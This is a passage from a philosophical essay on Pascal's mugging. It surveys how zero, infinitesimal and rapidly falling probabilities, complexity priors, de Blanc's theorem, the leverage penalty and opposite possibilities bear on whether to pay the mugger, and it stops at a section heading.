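Suppose the mugger asks Pascal only to nod, not to hand over his wallet, and promises him 10^18 happy days in return. Nodding has no downside. Pascal thinks the mugger could possibly deliver but gives this a probability of zero, so nodding and not nodding both have an expected utility of 0. He should still nod, because nodding is better in one possible case and no worse in the others. If he is instead certain that the mugger can't deliver, the two options have the same outcome in every case he considers possible, and either choice is fine.

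When the mugger asks for the wallet, paying has an expected utility of −1 and refusing has an expected utility of 0, so there is no longer a tie that dominance could break. Vallentyne says the errors he corrects are infinitesimally small and have little practical import, and he agrees that when the standard calculation ranks one option above another, the ranking is correct.

One of his principles shows why the price makes such a difference. If one option is better when the lottery is restricted to some finite set of numbers, and is still better for every larger finite set that contains that set, then it is better in the unrestricted lottery. Suppose ticket number 3 is free and its prize is 10^18 happy days. In a lottery restricted to *N* numbers, including 3, the ticket has one chance in *N* of winning. This is better than no chance, whatever *N* is, so Pascal should accept the ticket.

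Now suppose the ticket costs one happy day. In the restricted lottery it is worth

10^18 / *N*

days. It is a bargain when *N* is small. Once *N* is greater than 10^18, it is worth less than it costs, and adding more numbers only makes it worse. So Pascal shouldn't buy it in the unrestricted lottery. The same reasoning works for any finite prize and any positive price, because there is always a lottery big enough to make the ticket a bad buy.

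Vallentyne considers only finite prizes, and the argument comes out very differently for an infinite one. If ticket number 3 leads to an infinitely good heaven, it is worth ∞/*N* = ∞ however large *N* is. Buying it is then the better option in every restricted lottery that includes the number 3, at any finite price. By the convention 0 × ∞ = 0, on the other hand, the same ticket isn't worth a penny. Here are the results for all four kinds of offer, if the payoff is possible but has probability zero:

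| | The offer is free | The offer costs one happy day |
|---|---|---|
| Finite payoff | Tie at 0, and dominance favours accepting | Refuse, since −1 is less than 0 |
| Infinite payoff | Tie at 0 under the convention, and dominance favours accepting | Refuse under the convention, but buy by an extension of Vallentyne's principle |

In the bottom right corner, the convention changes the answer, and other reasons don't clearly support that change. Stochastic dominance also favours refusing there, but it compares only the probabilities of reaching each level of value, so it ignores null events just as the convention does. I am not confident in either answer for a true lottery of this kind. Pascal's mugger isn't offering such a lottery, though, and a victim who is certain that the mugger is lying can leave out the promised payoff, whether it is finite or infinite.

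### Infinite numbers with sizes

The symbol ∞ also causes problems when the probability is positive. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that the Wager is invalid even if we grant all its premises. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Her expected utility is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (something finite) = ∞

which is as high as if she had wagered for God outright. She could also let a lottery decide, or go and have a beer, as long as there is a positive probability that she will end up wagering for God anyway. A mugger who offered an infinite reward would have the same difficulty. Pascal could keep his wallet and explain that he might change his mind on the way home, and his expected utility would already be infinite.

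The difficulty arises because half of ∞ is ∞. Some philosophers therefore replace it with infinite numbers that have different sizes and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses the hyperreal numbers, which mathematicians can build from endless sequences of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on represents an infinite number called ω (omega). The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on represents 1/ω, which is infinitesimal. To multiply two hyperreal numbers, one multiplies their sequences term by term. For example,

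1/ω × √ω = 1/√ω
1/ω × ω = 1
1/ω × ω² = ω

These are the three rows of the earlier table. A limit records only what each sequence approaches, not how fast. A hyperreal number is defined by the whole sequence, so each product has a definite value, which is infinitesimal in the first row, finite in the second and infinite in the third.

Zero is also a hyperreal number, represented by the sequence 0, 0, 0 and so on. Multiplying it term by term with ω's sequence, 1, 2, 3 and so on, gives only zeros, so 0 × ω = 0 without any special convention. The same is true of every other infinite number in the system.

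Oppy considers a simpler system with only one infinite number and one infinitesimal, which is so small that taking part of it away makes no difference. In this system zero times infinity is 0, but infinity times the infinitesimal is undefined, because an infinite collection can be divided into infinitely many equal groups in more than one way. For example, we can divide the whole numbers into single numbers, pairs or groups of three, and we get infinitely many groups each time. So infinity divided by infinity has no single answer, and neither does infinity times its reciprocal, the infinitesimal. The mugger's offer would therefore have an undefined value in Oppy's system if the payoff were infinite and Pascal's credence were infinitesimal, but not if his credence were zero.

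### How small an infinitesimal?

Pascal seems to have thought about infinitesimal probabilities. In the Wager he imagines a game with an infinity of chances, of which only one is favourable, and says it would still be right to play for an infinity of infinitely happy life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives a reason to doubt this. If the probability is 1/∞ and we treat ∞ as an ordinary number, then ∞ × 1/∞ is 1. The infinite reward then adds only about one unit to the value of wagering, which might not make up for losing the pleasures of a secular life.

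Wenmackers (2018), in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?*, works this out with hyperreal numbers. A small enough infinitesimal credence neutralizes an infinite reward, so whether the Wager succeeds depends on the exact sizes of the credence and the reward. Wenmackers compares this to a version with finite rewards, where the exact numbers also matter.

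The mugging works the same way. Suppose the mugger promises Pascal one happy day every day forever, in return for a wallet worth one happy day. Ord would value this promise at 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. If Pascal's credence is 1/ω, the promise is worth exactly one day to him, and he should be indifferent. If the first happy day comes a day late, Ord's method gives ω − 1, and Pascal should refuse because the offer is worth 1/ω of a day less than the wallet. If every day is twice as happy, the total is 2ω and he should pay.

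The mugger can therefore repeat his old trick. Whatever infinitesimal credence *ε* Pascal admits to, 1/*ε* is an infinite number, and the mugger can promise 2/*ε*:

*ε* × 2/*ε* = 2

A credence of zero protects Pascal against every promise the mugger could make, whereas an infinitesimal credence protects him against any finite promise but not against a large enough infinite one.

When the stakes are finite, someone with an infinitesimal credence can behave exactly like someone with a credence of zero. Chen and Rubio describe a woman called Rene, who would accept a free ticket in a lottery with infinitely many tickets and a $10 prize, but wouldn't pay any amount of money for it. They infer that the ticket has a positive value for her that is smaller than every positive real number, so her credence in winning must be infinitesimal. But someone with a credence of zero who used dominance to break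 ties would make the same choices. To tell them apart, we would have to offer a large enough infinite prize, because Rene would then pay for her ticket and the other person still wouldn't.

Chen and Rubio work with the surreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal numbers. John Conway built them in stages, placing each new number between two sets of earlier ones. They show how much an infinitesimal credence can matter with an example about three gods. Zeus rewards his followers and damns everyone else, Athena rewards everybody, and Apollo rewards only atheists. The rewards are infinite but unequal. Apollo's, ω137, is greater than any finite multiple of Zeus's, ω100, which is itself greater than any finite multiple of Athena's. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in there being no god. She should be an atheist, because 0.1 × ω137 outweighs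 everything else. Now lower her credence in Apollo to 1/ω137 and raise her credence in there being no god to match. Apollo's reward contributes only

1/ω137 × ω137 = 1

to the value of atheism, and she should worship Zeus.

They conclude that, contrary to Pascal's hope, whether the Wager can persuade people depends on their credences. This is right, but it is less clear how anyone would come to have the credences they describe. In another of their examples, a man called Blaise has a ticket to salvation that he wouldn't sell at any price. After someone gives him "tons of evidence" that it is a fake, he is willing to sell it for a finite sum. They say his credence that the ticket is genuine must now be infinitesimal. But a finite amount of evidence divides the odds by a finite number, and an infinite expected utility divided by a finite number is still infinite. Blaise would need infinitely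 strong evidence before he was willing to sell. Pascal's experience of muggers doesn't give him infinitely strong evidence, so if his credence in one of them is infinitesimal, it must have been infinitesimal before he had any experience.

### Choosing the value of forever

The size of an infinite reward also depends partly on where we choose to stop counting. Ord adds up an endless series of happy days by stopping at ω, which is later than every ordinary day, but so is ω/2. Ord lists this among the theory's unsolved problems. If Pascal's credence is 1/ω, the promise of a happy day every day is worth one day if the sum stops at ω and half a day if it stops at ω/2, so the choice determines whether his wallet is a fair price or too much.

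The order of adding can matter even more. Suppose the mugger offers the St Petersburg gamble instead of eternal life. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2 happy days if this takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one day to the expected value, since ½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and ⅛ × 8 are all 1. If we add these up one toss at a time, the total is ω. Ord instead adds up the prizes in order of size (1 day, 2 days, 3 days and so on), and most of them contribute nothing because the game never awards them. The total is then about log₂ ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fraction of ω. If Pascal has a credence of 1/ω that the mugger will let him play, the offer is worth one happy day by the first method and an infinitesimal part of a day by the second.

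For some rewards, even the sign of the answer depends on the theorist's choice. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree in a "large" set of places. A set that leaves out only finitely many places is always large, but the theorist has to choose whether the set of odd-numbered places or the set of even-numbered places counts as large. Suppose the mugger promises an afterlife with one unit of happiness on the first day, two of misery on the second, three of happiness on the third, four of misery on the fourth, and so on. The running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... This afterlife is worth a little more than ω/2 if the set of odd places is large, and −ω/2 if the set of even places is. Ord prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether such a total is positive.

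Hyperreal numbers are still useful. We can use them to show what we can't with a single ∞, such as that twice as much happiness every day forever is better, or that a 90% chance of heaven is better than a 10% chance. These comparisons don't depend on which infinite number we assign to forever. Ord suggests that choosing ω may therefore be like choosing a platinum rod to define the metre, where another rod would have worked just as well.

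We can choose any infinite number to stand for forever as long as we only compare infinite rewards with each other and our probabilities are ordinary numbers. The choice matters when we multiply an infinite reward by an infinitesimal credence and compare the result with a wallet. The wallet is worth one day whichever number we choose, but halving that number while leaving the credence alone halves the value of the mugger's offer. To fix the product, both numbers would have to come from a common source, such as a lottery with one ticket for each day of the afterlife. Oppy remarks that nothing privileges one assignment of these values over another, and the mugger gives us even less basis for choosing one. Pascal might be able to say why he finds the mugger's story a thousand times less likely than another story, but he can't tell whether to start with a credence of 1/ω or 1/ω².

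## How fast the probability must fall as the promise grows

Someone with an ordinary positive credence can still refuse the mugger if her credence falls fast enough as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal did this early in the haggling, when he became more doubtful after the mugger offered him 20,000 livres. His wallet held only 10, so any probability below 1 in 2,000 justified keeping it.

Write *p*(*n*) for the probability that the mugger will keep a promise of *n* happy days, and suppose it follows a simple rule:

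*p*(*n*) = *c* / *n*^*a*

Here *c* is a small positive number and *a* sets the speed of the decline. The expected gain from the promise is

*p*(*n*) × *n* = *c* × *n*^(1 − *a*)

With *c* = 0.1, the expected gains in happy days are:

| Speed of decline | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000,000 | *n* = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = ½ | 1 | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| *a* = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *a* = 2 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 10^−19 |

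If *a* is below 1, the gain grows without limit, so some promise is big enough to outweigh Pascal's wallet. If *a* is exactly 1, the gain is *c* whatever the mugger offers. Pascal then refuses every promise if his wallet is worth more than *c*, and accepts every promise if it is worth less. If *a* is above 1, bigger promises are worth less to him than smaller ones.

To be safe from every offer, Pascal needs *p*(*n*) × *n* to be no more than the value of his wallet, measured in days, for every *n*. It isn't enough for this expected gain to shrink to zero eventually, because the mugger needs only one number that works. Suppose Pascal gives a probability of 10^−16 to every promise up to 10^20 days, and beyond that his probability falls in proportion to 1/*n*². A promise of 10^30 days is then worth only a millionth of a day to him, and larger promises are worth even less. But the mugger can still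 get the wallet by promising 10^20 days, which are worth 10,000 days to Pascal.

### Adding up every possible payoff

Now suppose that nobody has named a figure, and Pascal wants to know the expected utility of giving his wallet to a stranger who might reward him with any number of happy days. Let *q*(*n*) be the probability that he gets exactly *n* days, and suppose it is *k*/*n*² for some small constant *k*. These probabilities have a finite total, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. His expected number of days is

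*k* × (1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/9 + …) = *k* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)

The series in the last bracket has no finite sum. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed a half, and so do the next four terms, the next eight and so on. The running total takes about 10^43 terms to pass 100, but it eventually passes every finite number. So the expected utility is infinite, even though each possible reward contributes only *k*/*n* of a day. If the probabilities fell as 1/*n*³ instead, the expected utility would be finite. A decline with *a* = 2 is therefore fast enough for single promises but not for the whole distribution, for which *a* must be above 2.

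*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* argues that a bigger threat gives us less reason to pay. It starts from a prior proportional to 1/*n* for the size *n* of the world the mugger says he comes from, on the grounds that we know nothing about that size. A world of size *n* could also simulate universes of about *n* different sizes, so the probability that it would simulate one of exactly our size is about 1/*n*. Multiplying these gives 1/*n*². The paper's conclusion is right about each particular threat, but if a world of size *n* can hold about *n* people, the expected number of people at stake across all the possible worlds is still infinite.

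### Short descriptions of huge numbers

The complexity prior that worried Yudkowsky falls much more slowly than 1/*n*. It gives a hypothesis a probability of about 2^−*L* if the shortest program for it takes *L* bits (ones and zeros), so each additional twenty bits makes the hypothesis about a million times less probable. But as Yudkowsky points out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the stakes can grow much faster than the length of the program.

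Suppose the mugger offers to save 10^100 lives. We could reasonably answer that a full description of his home universe, powers and motives would take more than 332 bits. Since 2^−332 is about 10^−100, the expected value of the offer is less than one life. If he offers to save 10^(10^100) lives, then for the same answer to work, the description would have to be about 10^100 bits long, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is hard to believe the story is that complicated. Bostrom's 10^18 days correspond to only 60 bits, and Yudkowsky would give a probability lower than 10^−18 to a random person having such powers. He says the mugger needs a number built by at least two exponentiations to beat a complexity prior.

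Under a complexity prior, most large numbers wouldn't help the mugger. A typical hundred-digit number has no description much shorter than its own digits, which take about 332 bits, so its complexity lowers the probability by about as much as its size raises the stake. But a program of perhaps 40 bits could print 10^100. That lowers the probability by a factor of only about 10^12 and leaves a product of 10^88, before counting the improbability of the rest of the story. *p*(*n*) × *n* therefore jumps at numbers with short descriptions, and the mugger can choose one of those, such as 3^^^^3.

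*Finite or Unbounded Resources?* replies that a program that simulates *n* people has to keep track of all of them, so the complexity of their world should be about *n*, however short the name of *n* is. This argument confuses the length of a program with the memory it uses. A program that counts upwards forever needs more and more memory while its length stays the same.

We could instead penalize hypotheses for the memory or time they require. In his original post, Yudkowsky calls this a hack that solves the problem without any sign of being true. The penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less memory to simulate than real galaxies.

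### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that this problem affects much more than muggings. In de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent faces an unknown environment that turns whole numbers into whole numbers. The agent types in a number, the environment returns another, and the agent's utility depends on what comes back. It has tried a finite number of inputs so far. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

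1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits its results so far. A rule is computable if some program can work out its output for every input.
2. These probabilities don't fall too fast. If we number all possible programs, some computable formula gives a positive lower limit for each rule's probability, based on its program's number.
3. The agent's utilities are, in absolute value, at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

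He proves that the expected utility of every untried input is then undefined, because the sum that should give it doesn't converge.

The proof uses a function that grows faster than any computable one. For an untried input, let *B*(*j*) be the largest number that any of the first *j* programs returns, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function *F* can stay above *B*. If one did, we could write a program that finds its own number *m* on the list and returns *F*(*m*). A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to their own numbers. But *B*(*m*) is at least as large as anything program *m* returns, so it would be at least *F*(*m*), and *F* would not stay above *B*.

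For each *j*, de Blanc takes the program that returned *B*(*j*) and mechanically converts it into a new rule. The new rule reproduces all the results the agent has already seen, but for the untried input it returns something with a utility of at least *B*(*j*) in absolute value. Because the conversion is mechanical, the second assumption gives the new rule a probability of at least 1/*Q*(*j*), where *Q* is a computable function. *B* exceeds *Q* infinitely often, and whenever it does,

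probability × |utility| ≥ 1/*Q*(*j*) × *B*(*j*) ≥ 1

So the sum has infinitely many terms that are at least 1 in absolute value. A sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, so this one doesn't converge. By contrast, bounded utilities always give a finite sum. De Blanc concludes that, under these assumptions about probability, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded.

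De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this, of which a bounded utility function may be the simplest. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, have a utility function that no program can compute, or have a utility function that depends on something other than its own perceptions. De Blanc admits that it is questionable to assume utility depends on the agent's perceptions, since this is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves.

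The theorem gives Pascal no reason to pay, because it implies that refusing has no expected utility either. The result depends on the prior as well as on the utilities, so it doesn't show that everyone with unbounded utility is irrational, a misreading that LessWrong's entry on Pascal's mugging warns against. Someone can keep unbounded utility by adopting a prior that falls faster than the second assumption allows, if she can justify one.

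### Waiting to hear the promise

Bostrom's Pascal made the mugger's task easy by assigning the same probability to any promise. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, Baumann objects that it is extremely implausible that the probability doesn't depend on the promise. Pascal should wait to hear the offer, and the larger it is, the less he should believe it.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* replies that the same magic would produce any amount. This seems right, but only for a genuine mugger, who may find a larger promise as easy to keep as a smaller one.

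Pascal could answer that the size of the promise is evidence about who is making it. Frauds have an incentive to exaggerate, so an outrageous number should make him more suspicious. But there is a limit to this effect. Suppose a genuine wizard had a one-in-a-trillion chance of promising exactly 3^^^^3 days. Even if every fraud were certain to promise exactly that, hearing it would divide the odds that the stranger is genuine by only a trillion. Pascal's probability would fall from 10^−16 to about 10^−28, which makes no practical difference when the stake is 3^^^^3. For the promise to lower his probability enough, he would have to think that genuine wizards practically never name such numbers.

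Pascal could also give unlimited powers probability zero, despite the drawbacks of doing so, and assume that the mugger's powers have some unknown finite limit. A promise of *n* days can then come true only if the limit is at least *n*, so *p*(*n*) falls towards zero as *n* grows. How fast it falls depends on what Pascal thinks the limit might be, and he can't work that out from anything he has seen in the alley.

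*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* tries to strengthen Baumann's case by arguing that nobody could have a probability for promises in general. The mugger might say anything, including that some program will eventually finish, and no general method can settle all such claims. The essay also argues, wrongly, that if every possible promise has a positive probability, the infinite total must be 1 or infinity, both of which it considers ridiculous. Infinitely many positive probabilities can have a much smaller total. For example, a half of 10^−16, a quarter of it, an eighth of it and so on add up to 10^−16. The argument about programs is better, but it shows only that Pascal can't compute an ideal probability, and he still has to decide without one, just as he does when he chooses whether to take an umbrella.

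Refusing to name a number in advance stops the mugger from tailoring his offer, but he can still guess. If *p*(*n*) × *n* grows without limit, a large enough guess will succeed.

### Splitting the payment into pennies

Gwern proposes a "linear" prior, which shrinks exactly as fast as the reward grows (*a* = 1). A slower decline leaves the agent open to mugging. A faster one also stops the mugger, but Gwern argues that it makes people inconsistent. Suppose the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, with a proportionally smaller reward each time. With a faster decline, the agent might accept every penny deal but reject the $20 deal, although the total payment and promised reward are the same. A linear prior is supposed to prevent this.

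It doesn't, as an example shows. Suppose the mugger always promises 1,000 times what he takes, the victim values each dollar equally, and her prior is *p*(*n*) = 0.1/*n*, with *n* in dollars:

| | One payment of $20 | Each payment of a penny |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | $20,000 | $10 |
| Probability | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected reward | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Decision | Refuse | Accept |

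Under a linear prior every promise has the same expected reward, so she accepts whenever the price is low enough. A rule of this form treats the two arrangements alike only if the probability doesn't fall at all, and Bostrom's Pascal was mugged because he followed that rule. If the penny deals all depend on whether the same man is genuine, she might notice that together they amount to the $20 deal and refuse them all. But someone whose probabilities fall faster could notice this too, so the example is no reason to prefer the linear prior.

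Gwern also has doubts about it, because it seems strange to expect the same constant gain from every deal, and most people's confidence in ordinary offers doesn't fall so regularly. For instance, it isn't clear whether one should switch to a linear decline when the promise reaches millions or only when it exceeds the total wealth of the Earth.

### A prior from life experience

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for a much faster decline in the probability in his GiveWell post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. The post starts with the example that a restaurant averaging 4.75 stars over 200 reviews is probably better than one averaging 5 stars over three. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for the number of reviews by, in effect, giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of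 3.66. A beer with one five-star review then scores about 3.8, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

Karnofsky treats the mugger's claim as an unreliable review. Suppose life experience has taught you that the values of your actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that a particular action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of *X* as well. The standard method is to average the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

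(0 × 1 + *X* × 1/*X*²) / (1 + 1/*X*²) = *X* / (*X*² + 1)

The adjusted value is 0.5 if *X* is 1, about 0.1 if *X* is 10, and about a millionth if *X* is a million. A threat to harm a hundred people therefore deserves less attention than a threat to harm one, and a threat to harm 3^^^3 people deserves practically none. For large *X*, a decline with *a* = 2 gives the same result.

This is good advice about rough estimates of what a charity achieves, which was Karnofsky's main subject. As an answer to the mugger, it depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error had a fixed standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value would be *X*/101, which grows without limit as *X* does. The other is that the prior is a bell curve, which gives extremely low probabilities to extreme values. Under this prior, the probability that an action is worth more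 than 100 standard deviations is about 10^−2,174. Nobody's life experience includes enough actions to justify a probability that low. A complexity prior gives far higher probabilities to extreme values, because laws of physics that allow enormous payoffs needn't be much more complicated than laws that don't.

Karnofsky concedes that it is hard to choose a prior. When BeerAdvocate reduced the number of imaginary reviews, its rankings changed dramatically. For charities, it isn't even clear which average to start from. He trusts his intuitions about such cases more than the formal model, and would keep them if the model turned out to be flawed.

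### The leverage penalty

In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for a linear decline. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's fates. Most of them must have only ordinary influence, so you are very unlikely to be the one who decides what happens to the rest.

*Pascal's Muggle* calls this a leverage penalty and quantifies it. The paper counts someone as responsible for another person's fate only if at most ten people share the responsibility, and it assumes that at most ten such decisions settle any one person's fate. Each person then has at most 100 others responsible for her, so a population of *X* people contains at most 100*X* such relationships. Anyone responsible for all *X* people is in *X* of these relationships, so at most 100 people can be responsible for everyone. The probability that a randomly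 chosen person is one of them is therefore at most 100/*X*.

If the rest of the mugger's story has a probability of 10^−16, the expected number of lives saved by paying him is then at most

10^−16 × 100/*X* × *X* = 10^−14

however large *X* is. Unlike the other proposals, this one explains why the probability should fall in proportion to the promise. It applies less directly to Bostrom's mugger, who promises happy days to Pascal alone. One could extend it by counting days instead of people. If Pascal is going to live for another 10^18 days, it is surprising that today happens to be the day on which he decides whether to have them.

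Gwern objects that the penalty makes people absurdly pessimistic about ordinary problems. What we do about global warming will affect billions or trillions of future people, so we would have to start out believing that our chance of making a difference is one in billions or trillions. But that is only a prior, and evidence can overcome it. Yudkowsky considers a more extreme case, in which the hundred billion humans who have ever lived decide the fate of 10^80 centuries of future life. The penalty gives our being in that position a prior probability of about 10^−68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. If only people on the early Earth have experiences like ours, looking around the room can give us that much evidence.

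A more serious objection, also from Gwern, is that the universe may be infinite. If it contains infinitely many people, each of them could affect *X* others, because there are always more people to affect. The counting argument then gives no limit. Yudkowsky replies that if the trouble arises only with infinity, the problem may lie with infinity itself. That is possible, but cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, and it would be odd to reject them just to resolve Pascal's mugging.

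The penalty also fails to make every huge offer worthless. Suppose someone gives a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to a promise to save 3^^^3 lives for five dollars. That is one expected life for five dollars, which is quite a bargain. In Yudkowsky's example she haggles, and the mugger agrees to save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The smaller promise is 500 times more probable, so she now expects to save one life for a penny, and goes away happy. To prevent this, Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. For a hypothesis that takes *L* bits to describe and puts *n* lives in her hands, the expected number of lives is roughly

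2^−*L* × 1/*n* × *n* = 2^−*L*

If no program in the coding system is the beginning of another, these numbers add up to at most 1 over all hypotheses, so the whole sum converges.

This doesn't contradict de Blanc's theorem, even though the stakes are still unbounded and every hypothesis still has a positive probability, because the combined prior violates his second assumption. To know how heavily to penalize a program, one has to know how many people's fates one would control if it were true. No algorithm can determine this for every program, because some programs run forever without giving an answer. So the probabilities have no computable lower limit, which the proof requires. An AI could at best approximate such a prior.

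### A hole in the sky

Yudkowsky worries mainly that the leverage penalty could make someone ignore overwhelming evidence. He imagines a mugger who offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. The victim refuses, because she gives this a probability of about one in 10^(10^100). The mugger then tears open the sky and reveals a giant image of himself at a keyboard. She accepts that he has strange powers but still refuses, insisting that he can't possibly be about to save that many people. A few days later, a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The victim rejects them because they imply that humanity could one day create 10^(10^100) descendants. Yudkowsky calls her a Pascal's Muggle, after the people in *Harry Potter* who have no magic.

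A person can take in only a limited amount of evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a century of sensory data at a million bits a second, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. He puts the largest possible likelihood ratio at 10^(10^26). His figures imply about 10^(4 × 10^16), but either number is far too small to overcome a prior of one in 10^(10^100), let alone one in 3^^^3.

*Finite or Unbounded Resources?* replies that this misapplies probability theory. By Bayes' theorem, evidence can overcome a prior of 1/3^^^^3 if it would be about that improbable were the claim false. If you saw a machine pick 7 at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 3^^^^3, you should believe that it picked 7, just as you would believe a newspaper that printed a winning lottery number. A vivid enough demonstration could support the mugger's claim in the same way, if almost nothing else could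 produce it.

The logic is correct, but the condition is hard to meet. A commenter on the post points out that any experience could come from random noise in the brain, which limits the evidence just as the possibility of rigged coin tosses did. If the probability of hallucinating a hole in the sky is one in a trillion, seeing one multiplies the odds by at most a trillion. If you seem to see the machine pick 7, you have much more reason to think that you misunderstood the machine than that you witnessed an event with a probability of 1/3^^^^3. The post accepts that theories beginning with "I'm dreaming" may dominate in practice, and says they should. So the Bayesian reply shows that evidence could in principle overcome a tiny prior, but it doesn't help a person with an ordinary brain.

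Another reply is that the victim needn't believe the mugger to pay him. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable when he is genuine than when he isn't, her probability rises from 1/3^^^3 to about 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so she should hand over the five dollars. She would do the same for a larger promise backed by equally strong evidence. Her decisions now depend on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the number, which seems much more sensible.

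Yudkowsky finds this overly clever, because the victim would be paying a man she is almost certain is lying. The oddity is clearer in other choices, such as a bet on a horse race. Suppose the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth, a particular horse will win tomorrow. Most people who had just watched him open the sky would become somewhat more confident that the horse would win. The victim wouldn't, because she still thinks the probability that he can save all those people is practically zero, and the bet is only for money.

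Yudkowsky says that in her place he would decide that his prior had been wrong. Strong evidence for something he had thought almost impossible would make him reconsider how he arrived at the tiny number, instead of just multiplying it by the likelihood ratio. Most scientists would surely do likewise. The difficulty is that his present probability has to take account of what he would think later. Suppose he gives a probability of 10^−12 to seeing such a display, and would then give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being genuine. His probability today must be at least

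10^−12 × 10^−3 = 10^−15

This is vastly more than 1/3^^^3, so expected utility tells him to pay at once, before anything has happened to the sky.

He anticipates this argument and has the mugger make it. He replies that he is being incoherent, but that this is acceptable for someone with limited computing power. He compares it to giving a theorem a probability of 50% and raising it after someone shows him a lemma that makes the proof obvious. The comparison isn't very convincing, because he keeps the higher probability for the theorem once he has seen the lemma. In the case of the hole in the sky, he has also worked out what he would believe, but he goes back to the lower probability when he stops imagining it.

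Doubts about the rate of decline cause a similar problem. Suppose Pascal is 99.9% sure that *p*(*n*) should fall as 0.1/*n*, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it should fall only as 0.1/√*n*. The slower rule contributes

0.001 × 0.1/√*n* × *n* = √*n* / 10,000

to the expected gain, which exceeds one happy day once the promise is above 100 million days. The slowest decline he takes seriously ends up determining what he does, however confident he is in a faster one. *Finite or Unbounded Resources?* rejects this kind of argument because one could use it against any conclusion at all, and because a person who doubted all her probabilities in this way couldn't make them add up to 1. The second complaint doesn't apply here, since *p*(*n*) is the probability that he keeps a promise he has already made, and the probabilities for different promises don't have to add up to anything.

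## Opposite possibilities and errors in estimating tiny probabilities

Pascal has so far counted the remote benefits of paying but none of the remote benefits of refusing. The decision table for Bostrom's mugger has 0 beside "Keep the wallet". But strange things could also happen to Pascal after he refuses, and some could be as good as anything the mugger promised.

Write *p* for the probability that Pascal gets a payoff *V* if he pays, *q* for the probability that he gets it if he refuses, and *c* for the value of his wallet. Paying then has the higher expected utility only if

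(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *c*

When *p* and *q* are equal, the left side is 0 however large *V* is. So Pascal could keep his wallet, go on maximizing expected utility and still admit that the mugger might be genuine.

### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan defend this reply, which they model on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager. In their dialogue, the mugger has brought several friends into the alley, and Pascal is reaching for his wallet when a stranger interrupts. The stranger asks how likely it is that one of the friends will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he turned the mugger down. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal thinks it is no less likely than the mugger keeping his promise.

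On this account, the mugger wins by directing Pascal's attention to one remote possibility. Pascal includes it in his calculation but leaves out opposite possibilities that he would have found just as credible if he had thought of them.

Pascal first tries to justify the cancellation by supposing that all outcomes that would overturn the laws of nature have the same minimal probability. The stranger points out that this can't be right, because two independent miracles are less likely together than either is alone. He suggests a weaker condition, that for every outlandish outcome of paying there must be an outlandish outcome of refusing with the same probability and the same reward. For example, the wallet might grow wings and fly into a kitchen sink. The sink is more likely to be the mugger's if he takes the wallet home and Pascal's if Pascal keeps it, but as far as anyone can tell, these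 two possibilities balance.

Hiller and Hasan don't want to ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car slightly raises the risk of harm from climate change. They think a driver should count that risk because not driving carries no matching risk. Their mugger objects that one could divide any serious danger into negligible pieces. For example, he might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. The stranger answers that these possibilities don't cancel out, because Pascal can make every one of them less likely by stepping back.

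### A stadium of silent strangers

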